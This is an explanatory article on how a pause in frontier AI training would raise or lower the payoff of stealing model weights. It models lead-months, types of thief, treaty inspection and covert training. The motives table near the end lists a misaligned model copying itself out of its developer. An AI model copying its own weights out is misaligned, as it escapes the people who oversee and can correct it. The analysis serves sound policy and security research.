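# How a Pause in Frontier AI Training Changes the Payoff of Stealing Model Weights

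## What a training pause stops and what stolen weights provide

The frontier of artificial intelligence is the capability of the strongest existing models, whether or not their developers have released them. Developers advance it by training new models, usually with more computing power and better methods than before. A model's weights, a very large file of numbers, store what it learns in training, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. A pause in frontier training is a proposed international agreement under which governments would stop, cap or slow the training of stronger models, mainly to give safety research time to catch up.

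A pause in frontier training keeps stolen model weights competitive for longer. In a race, the developer and its competitors train better models within months, so the thief must steal again or fall behind. If a treaty stops everyone from training better models, one theft keeps the thief level with the leaders for as long as the treaty lasts. A government or criminal group can then justify spending considerably more on the break-in. How much more depends mainly on how long the treaty holds and how quickly the thief would have caught up without stealing.

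According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But RAND (2024), the US research organisation, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day was irreversibly leaked.

### The file and what it saves

To train a model, a developer runs an enormous amount of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusts its numerical weights to improve its predictions. RAND cited an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (one GPU-year is a year's work for a single graphics chip), and reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights are the product of that spending and of the data gathering and engineering around it. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights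 in use, describes them as holding this investment "in a compact, executable form".

Running a trained model, which is called inference, costs very little per use compared with training it. RAND put the price in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). At that price, the $78 million that reportedly went into training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief with the weights pays only for the output. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, accordingly treats access to the weights as "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". The thief still needs the model's architecture, the layout of the network that the weights fill, but RAND thought a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

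Model weights are easy to move. Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* estimates that a trillion-parameter model takes up a few terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive. Anyone with unthrottled access could copy the weights trivially, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), so defenders have to deny that access. This is harder once the model is serving customers. *CloakLM* explains that developers train on fairly uniform clusters that they control closely, but they serve customers from rented chips and shared data centres in many places, and the same unchanged file answers millions of requests. A training freeze would keep that file in service for years instead of months, giving attackers more time to find a way in and more reason to try.

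### What the file lacks

Stealing a model's weights does not provide the chips needed to run it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a thief who served a stolen model to the public on the scale of a leading developer would spend far more on inference than the training had cost. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, gives the example of Russia, which lacks the hardware and economies of scale to undercut OpenAI on price. But an intelligence service that wants the model for hacking, surveillance or weapons work would need far fewer chips, and Banerjee lists this kind of misuse among the main reasons to steal weights.

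The file also does not contain the methods that produced it. Banerjee thinks weights reveal the architecture and not much else, except when a model has memorized its developer's internal documents, which a thief might extract by asking the right questions. One reader of the post doubted that this would work on current models. Banerjee adds that an attacker good enough to take the weights has probably taken many of the trade secrets as well.

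Stolen weights don't include the next model either, but a strong model can help its owner build a stronger one. *AI breakout time*, a proposal for an enforceable pause, is based on the expectation that going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to dangerous capabilities will take less time than going from 60 to 80, because existing models do part of the research. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes AI research five times as fast, and thinks that stealing it could let a lagging country overtake the leader. Under a freeze, almost all of this benefit would go to rule-breakers and outsiders, because the treaty would bar the developer that trained the model from using it to build a successor.

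### Secrets and outputs

Weights are one of three things worth taking from an AI developer. The others are its algorithmic secrets (unpublished methods that make training cheaper or more effective) and its models' outputs, which a rival can train on.

Algorithmic secrets are far easier to take than weights. A researcher can remember one and, as Brundage notes, pass it on in a sentence or two, and people often change employers. He expects that protecting most of these secrets would cost too much. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, also considers them extremely hard to protect at SL5 in its *AI 2040 transparency plan*. SL5 is the highest of RAND's five security levels and is meant to stop the most capable states. The group guesses that about 14 percent of algorithmic progress would leak even if researchers and auditors were confined on site and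 forbidden to communicate with the outside. It guesses about 47 percent with more ordinary filtering and about 67 percent if nearly all research were public. These are rough guesses, and the group's members say they are not security experts. They prefer a plan that publishes the research and secures the weights.

A stolen training method is useful only to a thief who can train a model with it, which takes chips and, during a pause, a hidden training run. Stolen weights can be used as soon as they arrive, so they are the natural target for a thief who wants a frontier model now and would rather not be caught training one.

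Distilling a model means training another model on its outputs, which copies part of its ability without access to its weights. Much distillation is routine. As Toner (2026) told the US Senate, Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics distil commercial models with little objection. The objections are to competitors who do it at scale. Just Security published a call for sanctions on Chinese laboratories that distil capabilities without paying to develop them. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek used its o1 model to build R1. Brundage had seen no conclusive proof of that, and noted that R1 still fell short of OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks.

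Distillation gives a partial copy, and in a race the leader usually has a better model by the time the copy is ready. Under a freeze the leader's model would stay the same, so a follower could keep collecting its outputs for years, if the agreement let the follower train on them. Distillation would then be a slower but more legal substitute for theft, which would remove some of the extra payoff from stealing weights.

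### Three kinds of limit

People use "pause" for agreements that would affect someone who steals model weights quite differently. The strictest is a full freeze, under which all parties stop training stronger models and stop research towards them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) favours a freeze of this kind, called the Halt, which is a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI until the field has good reason to think it can resume safely. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has since published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

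A compute cap limits the computation used to train a model. Governments might agree, for example, that no single training run may use more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations by a computer). Developers under such a cap could still improve their models through better data and through algorithmic progress, which lets them reach the same capability with less computation. The frontier would therefore keep advancing, and a stolen model would fall further behind it.

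Pacing slows the frontier without stopping it, by requiring waits, tests or reviews between models. In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. If a pacing rule doubled the interval between models, a stolen model would stay at the frontier about twice as long.

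Real plans combine limits with pauses. In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's main scenario, the United States and China agree on limits in 2029, pause in 2035 when models match top human experts, and resume in 2040.

The value of stolen weights depends heavily on which limit applies. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers a case in which the compute used to train frontier models levels off, as it would under a cap. Stealing a model then saves the thief the cost of training an equal one, which has been falling about fourfold a year as chips and methods improve. A model that costs $100 million to reproduce today would cost about $6 million in two years, so by this reasoning a limit on training does not preserve the value of stolen weights. But this assumes that the thief is free to train an equal model. Under a freeze that holds followers where they are, a lagging state cannot lawfully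 do so, and the falling cost does not help it.

### Three kinds of thief

A state inside the agreement has accepted the limit and, in most plans, inspections. If it was behind when it signed, the treaty may keep it behind. Stealing the leader's weights closes the gap without a training run, so inspectors who look only for training would find nothing. The difficulty comes afterwards, when the state has to run the model on declared or hidden chips. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues for guarding weights because a leak would "greatly accelerate covert projects", though it says a leak would not necessarily be fatal to the agreement.

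A state outside the agreement faces no inspectors and can use stolen weights however it likes, including for further training. The theft lets it start from the frontier rather than behind it, while the countries it stole from have promised to pause frontier training. It is still limited by hardware, which is why export controls on chips matter so much to any pause that leaves out a large country.

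Non-state groups have the fewest chips and the least interest in keeping up with other developers. A criminal or terrorist group cares whether a model can do a particular harmful task, and last year's model may be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes amateur hackers among those whom closed weights attract, and warns that thieves could remove the safeguards without the reputational or legal concerns that restrain a company. The length of a pause matters to these groups mostly because it gives defenders time. If defenders use that time to fix the weaknesses the model can exploit, the stolen copy loses value even though no stronger model exists.

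### Where the argument comes from

This argument doesn't seem to come from any single text. Parts of it appear in writing on security and treaties, by people who were mostly addressing other questions. The first half comes from Banerjee, who doubts that stolen weights would sell for much, since openly available models may be only a couple of months behind. His reasoning applies while developers are racing, but it fails once the frontier stops moving for everyone. In the writing on treaties, Barnett and Scher list the security of weights and the security of algorithmic secrets as separate research questions for a short-term pause.

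*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that poor security somewhat reduces the incentive to race, because winning gives only a short lead if a rival can easily steal the winner's model. By the same reasoning, a leader that expects its weights to be stolen during a pause, when it can't regain its lead through further training, has a reason not to agree to one.

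The closest thing to a plain statement about incentives is *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (August 2026), which records a conversation with antra, a contributor at the research group Anima Labs. Antra argued that a pause makes the reward for defection enormous, because AI gives power and benefits even to someone who uses it in secret, while weapons of mass destruction are of little use unless other countries know about them. Antra was talking about secret development, but the argument applies almost unchanged to theft, which is cheaper than development.

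*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), is the closest formal treatment. It models a leader and a follower that both halt, where the follower may cheat by secretly resuming research. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen frontier. Two years in, it would need only 5.74 months because both sides have kept adding chips, so the leader would have less time to notice and respond. In the worked example, after month 18.9 the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

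In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the gradual spread of knowledge from the leader, which closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. The equation has no term for a theft that closes the whole gap overnight. Gan's case of two equal competitors suggests what such a theft would do, since a follower with the leader's weights matches its capability. Between equals, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, and an agreement can work only if a cheater needs a long lead for it to be decisive. In Gan's example, cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if the decisive lead is twelve months, but cannot begin if six months is enough. The exact timing deserves little trust, because the payoffs are illustrative and the case assumes equal computing power, which many thieves would lack. The direction of the effect is more credible, since a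 successful theft uses up response time that the treaty depends on.

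## How much longer a stolen model stays useful under a freeze

Gan's equations leave out theft, so the calculation below, made for this reference, illustrates the extra payoff from stealing weights during a pause. It assumes one thief, one theft and round numbers, and requires no mathematics harder than the area of a triangle.

### The gain over the thief's own models

Capability can be measured in months of frontier progress, so a model seven months behind the frontier is as good as the best model was seven months ago. The rate of progress varies by field. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a newsletter post from August 2026, gives doubling times for AI capabilities of seven months in software development and five months in cybersecurity. At those rates, a seven-month lead is a factor of 2 in software development and about 2.6 in cybersecurity.

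The lag, L, is the number of months by which the thief's own best model trails the frontier. The examples here use L = 7. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses the same figure for the American lead over China.

On the day of the theft the thief gets a model L months better than anything it has made. The stolen file then stays as it is while the thief's own models improve. If they improve by s months of progress for each month on the calendar (the catch-up speed), then after t months the stolen copy is ahead of them by

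L − s × t

until that reaches zero and the thief may as well delete it. In a race s is 1, so the stolen copy is seven months ahead on the first day, four months ahead after three months, and no use after seven.

A lead is worth more if it is bigger or lasts longer, so it makes sense to add it up over time. The total is the area under a graph of lead against time. In a race with a lag of L months, that area is a triangle L high and L wide, so the total is L²/2, or 24.5 lead-months for a seven-month lag. A lead-month is a lead of one month held for one month.

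A full freeze sets s to zero, so the lead stays at L for the T months the freeze lasts. This adds a rectangle of area L × T. When the freeze ends, the lead shrinks as before, so the total is L × T + L²/2. A 12-month freeze gives 84 + 24.5 = 108.5.

Models still improve under a compute cap, but more slowly, so s is between zero and one. The triangle is as high as before but longer, because the thief's own models take L/s months to catch up with the stolen one. Its area is L²/(2s). At s = 0.3, the stolen model stays ahead for 23 months and the area is 81.7.

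| Regime (lag of 7 months) | Formula | Months until the copy is useless | Total gain (lead-months) | Compared with a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | L²/2 | 7 | 24.5 | 1 |
| 3-month delay, then a race | L × T + L²/2 | 10 | 45.5 | 1.9 times |
| Lasting cap, s = 0.3 | L²/(2s) | 23 | 81.7 | 3.3 times |
| 12-month freeze, then a race | L × T + L²/2 | 19 | 108.5 | 4.4 times |
| 36-month freeze, then a race | L × T + L²/2 | 43 | 276.5 | 11.3 times |

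In the last column, a freeze multiplies the race value by 1 + 2T/L, and a lasting cap multiplies it by 1/s. The freeze multiple is therefore largest for thieves who are close behind. A thief three months behind gains 4.5 lead-months from a theft in a race and 40.5 from a theft at the start of a 12-month freeze, nine times as much. For a thief a year behind, the same freeze only triples the gain, from 72 to 216 lead-months. The distant thief still has more to gain in total, but the treaty changes its calculation less.

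Nobody knows in advance how long a freeze will last, but the thief needs only its expected length, because the total gain rises linearly with T. If a 36-month freeze has an even chance of collapsing after 12 months, its expected length is 24 months and the expected gain is 192.5. Even a treaty that is already failing adds to the value of a theft. Finke recommends that a state withdrawing from an agreement give four months' notice. If the limits hold during that time, a theft on the day of the notice is worth 52.5, about twice its value in a race.

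A thief gains most by stealing the model on the day the freeze begins. Each month of waiting after that reduces the gain by L lead-months, so a theft halfway through a 12-month freeze is worth 66.5. Stealing a month early loses more than stealing a month late. It brings the total to 96.5, because the thief's own models gain a month on the copy before the freeze starts, leaving a lead of six months instead of seven throughout the freeze. Negotiators who announce a start date in advance therefore also tell thieves when to be ready.

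The race might be faster after a pause than before it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) warns that unused computing power that builds up during an agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves. In Gan's calibration, research capacity doubles every year that a pause lasts. If the race resumed at twice its old speed after 12 months, the final triangle would shrink by half and the total would be about 96 instead of 108.5. After 36 months the race would run at eight times its old speed, but the total would still be 255 because nearly all of the gain comes from the freeze itself.

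### Position relative to the leader

The gain compares the thief with where it would have been without the theft, but a government may care more about how the thief compares with the leader. In a race, the thief matches the leader on the day of the theft, is a month behind a month later, and keeps falling back until it is seven months behind. At that point its own models overtake the stolen one and the gap stops growing. In a full freeze, the thief stays level with the leader until the freeze ends. Under a cap that slowed everyone to 0.3 of race speed, it would take 23 months to fall as far behind as it does in seven months of a race.

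The thief's gain is the distance it would have been behind the leader without the theft, minus the distance it is still behind. Consider a thief that would otherwise be seven months behind three months after the theft. If the race has continued, it is three months behind and has gained four months. If training has been frozen, it is level with the leader and has gained all seven.

The two measures give different results when a limit applies to the leader but not to its followers. The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. A thief in that situation would stay level with the leader all year, but its gain from the theft would shrink to nothing over the same period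 because its own models would have reached the frontier anyway. With a seven-month lag and steady catch-up, the total gain is 42, or 1.7 times the race value, however long the leader's halt lasts. The theft is therefore worth much less than it would be under a full freeze, even though the thief stays level with the leader in both cases.

How much it matters to be level with the leader depends on the use. For a company selling access to its model it matters a great deal. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model an industry in which customers choose between AI suppliers partly by how capable each one's model is compared with the others. The value of a model then falls even if nobody touches it. They write the rate of loss as the sum of three terms:

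- a baseline for wear on servers and upkeep of code;
- the growth rate of the frontier, multiplied by 1 + θ(1 − 1/N), where N is the number of suppliers and θ measures how strongly customers respond to capability;
- a penalty that grows with the model's distance behind the leader.

With five suppliers and θ = 1, the multiplier in the second term is 1.8, so an unchanged model loses 1.8 percent of its value for each percent by which the frontier grows. A race lowers the value of a stolen model through both the second and third terms, while a full freeze sets both to zero and leaves only the upkeep. Zhang and Zhang assume that the frontier always grows, so a freeze is an extension of their model. Their model is also about sellers, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that a thief would make much money from selling. A state that wants a stolen model for finding flaws in other countries'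 software is in a position partly similar to a seller's, since its results depend on how good the defenders' models are.

Matching the leader's capability also requires chips. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates, as a rule of thumb, that a tenfold increase in the computation used to run a model is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase (roughly a fivefold increase) in the computation used to train it. The rule is the paper's own simplification and works better for some tasks than others. By that rule, a thief who can use only a hundredth as much computation as the leader on each task gets the results of a model trained with about 25 times less computation. Training computation grew about fivefold a year between 2020 and 2024, so that gap equals about two years' growth. The same chip shortage also handicaps the thief's own models, so it puts the thief far behind the leader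 but leaves the gain from the theft roughly unchanged.

If a model is stolen during a race, the victim regains its lead in seven months by carrying on as before. In a freeze, it has to wait for the treaty to end. Whether this is a disaster depends on what a lead can be used for during the pause. Gan finds that a leader who waits out a 36-month pause while its rival secretly trains past it would still be first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts, at month 39.6, because the leader does its own research so much faster. The rival's temporary lead is decisive only if the rival can use it before then, and the same is true of a thief who only catches up with the leader.

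### What the numbers assume

The arithmetic uses a single scale for capability, but lags differ by field. For a thief interested in hacking, the relevant lag is the one in hacking, which may be longer or shorter than seven months.

The value of the theft also depends on which model the thief takes. Published lags usually compare released models, and developers keep stronger ones in-house. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a formal model of rival AI firms, includes such a delay between having a capability and showing it. If the thief takes an internal model three months ahead of the public frontier, L rises from 7 to 10. The race value doubles to 50, and the value at the start of a 12-month freeze rises to 170. The calculation assumes that the thief uses the copy but does not train with it. It would not apply to Banerjee's example of an unreleased model that makes research five times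 as fast, because the thief's own catch-up speed would then depend on the theft.

Stolen weights are worth less if the thief has other ways to catch up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that less ambitious operations than stealing weights may also erase much of a leader's lead. If a thief could have cut its lag from seven months to four by stealing training methods before the freeze, the weights are worth 8 lead-months in a race and 56 in a 12-month freeze.

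In the totals, value is proportional to the size of the lead, so a seven-month lead held for one month counts the same as a one-month lead held for seven. That is probably wrong. If any lead is equally useful, whatever its size, the copy is worth 7 months of use in a race and 19 with a 12-month freeze, or 2.7 times as much. If value instead rises with the square of the lead, because a model far ahead can do things that weaker ones cannot, the freeze multiplies the payoff by 6.1. Zhang and Zhang lean towards this second view and assume that economic value accelerates as models cross thresholds such as being able to reason or write code. So the 4.4 in the table could reasonably be anything from about 3 to 6, and the freeze raises the payoff under all of these assumptions. The totals also count the thirtieth month as heavily as the third, which overstates the benefit of long freezes to a thief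 who wants to use the model soon.

Steady catch-up is a simplification too. In Gan's model, a follower learns quickly from a leader who is far ahead and slowly from one who is close. A follower six months behind a halted leader therefore closes most of the gap early, though it takes 12 months to close all of it. At the halfway point, a straight line would put the follower three months behind, while the simpler version of Gan's formula, which holds research speed constant, puts it less than two months behind. This lowers the thief's total gain from 36 lead-months to about 27. The race value at a six-month lag is 18, so the multiple falls from 2 to 1.5. The cap figure in the table is probably too high for the same reason, if copying is still possible under the cap.

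Finally, a thief needs to break in only once under a freeze. In a race, it would have to break in twelve times to stay within three months of the frontier for three years, and it would collect 198 lead-months. A single break-in at the start of a 36-month freeze would collect 252. Banerjee suspects that an attacker might get only one chance, because developers would tighten security afterwards, although he would not be surprised if there were many. The fewer chances an attacker has, the more sense it makes to save one for a treaty.

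### When theft pays

A larger gain doesn't make theft worthwhile by itself. Let G be the gain in lead-months, v the value of one lead-month to the thief, and p the chance that the operation succeeds. Let C be what the operation costs, q the chance that somebody traces it to the thief, and P the penalty if they do. Theft pays when

p × v × G > C + q × P

If a thief's cost plus expected penalty equals half the value of a successful theft in a race, the thief needs more than a 50 percent chance of success to justify an attempt during a race. The required chance falls to 15 percent under the lasting cap, 11 percent in a 12-month freeze, and a little over 4 percent in a 36-month freeze. An intelligence service could then justify operations that it would have rejected in a race as too unlikely to succeed.

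A treaty mostly changes G, but it also removes a limit on what G is worth. While training is legal, nobody should pay more to steal a model than it would cost to train an equal one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the development cost of closed models at hundreds of millions of dollars, and Banerjee guesses that some states might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights. The cost of matching a given model falls about fourfold a year, as described in the previous section, and the limit falls with it. Under a freeze that binds the thief, training an equal model is no longer a legal alternative, so the limit no longer applies.

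The chance of success is the least understood term, since no theft has been publicly confirmed. It may not be small for a strong state. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. It also says that some developers have promised to secure their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitments. A treaty gives attackers more time to break in and developers more time to strengthen their security. Whether theft becomes more or less likely depends on what the treaty requires of developers.

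A stolen model is easiest to trace if the thief lets others use it. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to respond to a secret passphrase in a way no other model would, then try the passphrase on any suspicious new service. This would catch a thief who published the model or sold access to it, but not an agency that used it only internally.

Treaty inspectors may do little to shorten the useful life of a stolen model. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, judges that restraining training is much easier than restraining inference and describes verifiable deletion of weights as an unsolved problem. So a thief who is caught and promises to destroy the copy may still have it. The rule therefore multiplies the gain by the chance that the theft succeeds, but not by the chance that it goes undetected. By contrast,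 inspectors who find a secret training run halfway through can stop it before it produces anything.

Exposure can end the treaty. If the victim discovers the theft six months into a 12-month freeze and goes back to racing, the thief gains 66.5 lead-months and loses the remaining 42. Those 66.5 lead-months are still 2.7 times what it would have gained in a race. The victim might also leave the treaty without knowing who stole the model, so the thief could lose the treaty even if no one traces the theft to it.

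For a state that signed the treaty because it wanted one, losing it may be the largest part of P. Finke assumes that signatories cannot shut down each other's AI infrastructure, and concludes that a state's main reason to comply would be the damage a violation would do to its reputation. That damage would be greater if trade between states stays valuable, which Finke considers uncertain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) measures an agreement's stability by how much defecting first would raise a state's chance of winning the race. It adds that an agreement is more stable the more it lowers the probability of catastrophe, since a state then loses more by leaving. A 2026 post about the AI Futures Project's scenario, *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, considers the breakdown of a deal a bigger and more underrated risk than a covert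 project.

Gan gives a numerical example of this trade-off for secret training. A country that keeps the agreement gets a payoff of 2.5, while one that secretly advances without a response from its rival gets 3.2. If both go back to racing, each gets 1.0. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it works and loses 1.5 if the rival finds out in time, so it stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery passes about 32 percent.

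Theft looks better to a cheater than secret training does. In Gan's example, the secret programme costs an extra 0.6 to run and raises the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 20 percent. A thief who copies an existing model avoids the extra cost, and also avoids the extra risk if running the copy adds no danger of its own. With both savings, a theft that raised the thief's share of strategic control from 50 to 70 percent would be worth 3.2 under Gan's formula, as much as a secret training programme that won all of it. The comparison is only as good as two of the formula's main inputs, the values of survival and of control, and Gan says no evidence guides either. Discovery also hurts a thief less than it hurts a secret trainer, because the thief goes back to racing with the leader's model.

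None of this restrains a thief outside the agreement, such as a state that never signed or a criminal group. Its P contains the same sanctions, retaliation or prison as it would without a treaty. A non-signatory may even want its theft to wreck the agreement, if the agreement was aimed at it.

The treaty also changes what else a lagging state could do. If it can't train openly, it can train in secret, and without good verification that would be a serious rival to theft. Take a state seven months behind that catches up in secret over 12 months and then stays level until a 36-month freeze ends. It collects 210 lead-months during the freeze, against 252 for a thief who was level from the first day. The difference is modest, and the secret trainer could go on past the frontier, which the thief cannot do with the file alone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds that a longer delay before new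 capabilities become visible makes secret development more attractive, because the cheater builds a larger lead before its rival can respond. (*Cooperating against Catastrophe* is about firms, but nothing in that step depends on it.)

Verification is meant to prevent covert training. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, report that about 99 percent of AI-relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare. A covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared data centres. As a rough illustration, a hidden project with one percent of its country's chips would run at about a tenth of race speed if, as Gan assumes, research speed rises with the square root of computing power. Over a 36-month freeze it would make 3.6 months of progress and collect about 65 lead-months, a quarter of what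 the thief gets.

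## When a pause does not raise the payoff of theft, or lowers it

The figures so far are based on the assumptions that a pause also stops the thief's own models from improving, that the thief does no research with the copy, and that a month's lead is worth the same with any model. Any of these can be false, and in some of those cases a pause adds nothing to the payoff of theft. In others, the thief may gain more from stealing during a race than during a pause.

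### If the follower keeps training

If only the leading developers pause and a follower seven months behind keeps improving at race speed, theft gains the follower 24.5 lead-months. This is the same gain as in a race, whether the pause lasts one year or ten.

The first limit on frontier training may bind companies in democratic countries but not China. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), sets out a three-step plan. The second step is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". China dismissed American warnings about AI that month as "fearmongering" (The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, 2026). The mood had shifted a little by November. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that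 President Trump announced "joint guardrails" after meeting Xi Jinping, and that the Communist Party's theory journal had warned days earlier that AI could threaten human survival. But the journal did not call for slowing down, and the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

A follower not bound by the pause might still slow down if it has been learning from the leaders' models. *America First*, a newsletter post written after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, speculates that if Chinese progress depends on American releases, slowing the American companies alone might slow everyone, even without a treaty. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, thinks distillation (training on another model's outputs) explains less of Chinese progress than many people in Washington believe. Fedasiuk attributes the efficiency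 of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and says Moonshot worked out for itself how to make many AI agents cooperate. On this account, stopping distillation would slow Chinese laboratories but not stop them.

The payoff for a thief not bound by the pause therefore lies between the race value and the freeze value, as it did in the previous section for the follower that needed a year to catch a halted leader.

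A treaty can also halt AI progress in a country that never signed it. A state with no serious AI developer gets its best models from other countries' open releases. If those countries join the freeze, its models stop improving too, and theft has the same payoff for it as for a signatory seven months behind.

If only the leaders pause, an outsider that keeps training and can build on a stolen model starts to pull ahead at once, seven months sooner than it would have without the theft. In a race, the theft would only bring it level with a leader that was already moving ahead. The stolen weights don't include the methods for building on the model, but a country with a strong developer of its own may already have good enough ones.

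### If a race builds something better to steal

A pause limits how good a model anyone can steal. Harjas (2026) argues on these grounds, in a December post titled *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, that American companies should not push the frontier until they can withstand attacks by states. The companies often say they must race to stay ahead of China, but Harjas replies that if China can steal what they build, racing risks handing it a superhuman automated researcher. The theft would also erase the American lead just when the companies needed it to allow slower, safer development.

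As evidence of weak security, Harjas cites a July break-in at OpenAI by Hacktron, a cybersecurity startup that took over two employee accounts. The break-in fell well short of copying several terabytes of weights out of a data centre, but it does suggest that a state could manage the early stages of a theft.

Leopold Aschenbrenner takes the same view of what is worth stealing in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He treats the possible theft of GPT-4's weights as a minor concern and worries more about the theft of the much stronger systems to come.

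A pause can lower the payoff of theft if the thief would otherwise have waited to steal a much better model. A thief with one chance could steal at the start of a 12-month freeze or, without a freeze, wait a year and steal then. If a month's lead is worth the same with either model, the freeze theft is worth 4.4 times as much as the race theft. Waiting is therefore worth more only if a month's lead with next year's model is worth more than 4.4 times a month's lead with this year's, which requires the value of a lead-month to double at least every 5.6 months. For a 36-month freeze the multiple is 11.3, but the thief would have waited three years, so a doubling every ten months would be enough.

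Nobody has measured how the value of a lead grows. If it doubled as fast as capabilities do by Noahpinion's figures (every seven months in software and every five in cybersecurity), a year of racing would multiply it by 3.3 in software and 5.3 in cybersecurity. The freeze multiple falls between the two. After three years, both would far exceed the 36-month freeze multiple. This objection gets stronger the longer the freeze lasts, because a freeze adds to the payoff at a steady rate while racing may multiply it.

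However, a pause only delays the arrival of more valuable weights to steal. Developers will build the same models when training resumes, and the risk of theft will then depend on whether they used the pause to improve their security. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the co-leader of a task force on SL5, guessed that most frontier companies were between SL2 and SL3 in May 2025. The task force hoped to give American companies the option of SL5 within three years. A pause would need to last three years to cover a programme of that length, so a one-year pause would leave it unfinished. SL5 may also restrict how companies use their models, since Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep running inference at all at that level.

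The argument supports an early pause much better than a late one, because a pause preserves whatever models already exist. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the pause begins when models match top human experts. A thief could then steal something close to the automated researcher that Harjas fears, and it could stay at the frontier for five years.

### If the thief wants the model for research

The effect of a pause depends on why someone wants the weights. Banerjee considers seven possible motives but raises two of them mainly to dismiss them.

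| Reason to steal | Banerjee's view | Effect of a full freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Selling access to the public | Unprofitable, because the victim has more chips and can respond with its best model | Little change, since the victim keeps its chips and its unreleased models |
| Learning how the developer made it | Weights alone teach little | Little lawful use for the knowledge until the freeze ends |
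| Removing safeguards to use it for surveillance or weapons | A real motive | The copy stays among the strongest models for longer |
| Selling the file to another state | Some might pay $100 million or more, but the value is doubtful | Buyers get longer use from it and cannot lawfully train an equal |
| Using an unreleased model for AI research | Worth a good deal if it speeds up research | The treaty bans this use, so it helps cheats and outsiders |
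| Publishing it on principle | Activists might, but states would risk a diplomatic cost | Everyone gets a frontier model that nothing soon replaces |
| A misaligned model copying itself out | Possible | The escaped copy faces no stronger models until training resumes |

Research is the use of stolen weights that might benefit a thief more in a race than in a pause. The previous section's calculation counted no benefit after the thief's own models caught up with the copy. But a thief that uses the copy for research ends up with better models of its own, and keeps that advantage after the copy is obsolete.

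In *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, China could raise its research speed by nearly 50 percent by stealing Agent-1, a model built by OpenBrain, the fictional leading American AI company. If a thief seven months behind gets a 50 percent speed-up until its own models match the stolen one, it reaches that point in 4.7 months instead of seven and stays 2.3 months ahead of where it would have been without the theft. Over three years of racing, the theft is then worth 95 lead-months, compared with 24.5 without the speed-up.

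Now suppose that a 12-month freeze starts on the day of the theft and that the thief obeys the research ban. The thief keeps its full seven-month lead for that year and does its research afterwards. Over the same three years it collects 151 lead-months, 1.6 times the race figure instead of 4.4 times. If the copy tripled the thief's research speed, as Agent-2 triples OpenBrain's algorithmic progress in the scenario, the total would be 171 lead-months in a race and 199 with the freeze, an increase of only about a sixth.

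The more a stolen model helps with research, the less a freeze adds to the payoff of stealing it. With a fixed speed-up, the freeze always adds something, because the theft can never put the thief more than seven months ahead of its old path. This no longer holds if each generation of models speeds up research more than the last. By August 2027 in *AI 2027*, the Chinese project is only two months behind, but its AIs multiply the pace of progress by 10 and the American ones by 25. In such a race, a few months' head start could decide the outcome, and a freeze that held would keep the thief from gaining it. These figures probably overstate the research benefit, since *AI 2027* attributes about half of normal AI progress to growth in computing power, which a stolen model does not supply.

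A thief might also ignore the ban on research. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty proposal from MIRI, describes an international body that would ban large training runs and restrict research. The speaker acknowledged that inspectors would have trouble telling harmless AI activity from dangerous activity. A state could use a stolen model for research in a data centre that appears to be doing something else.

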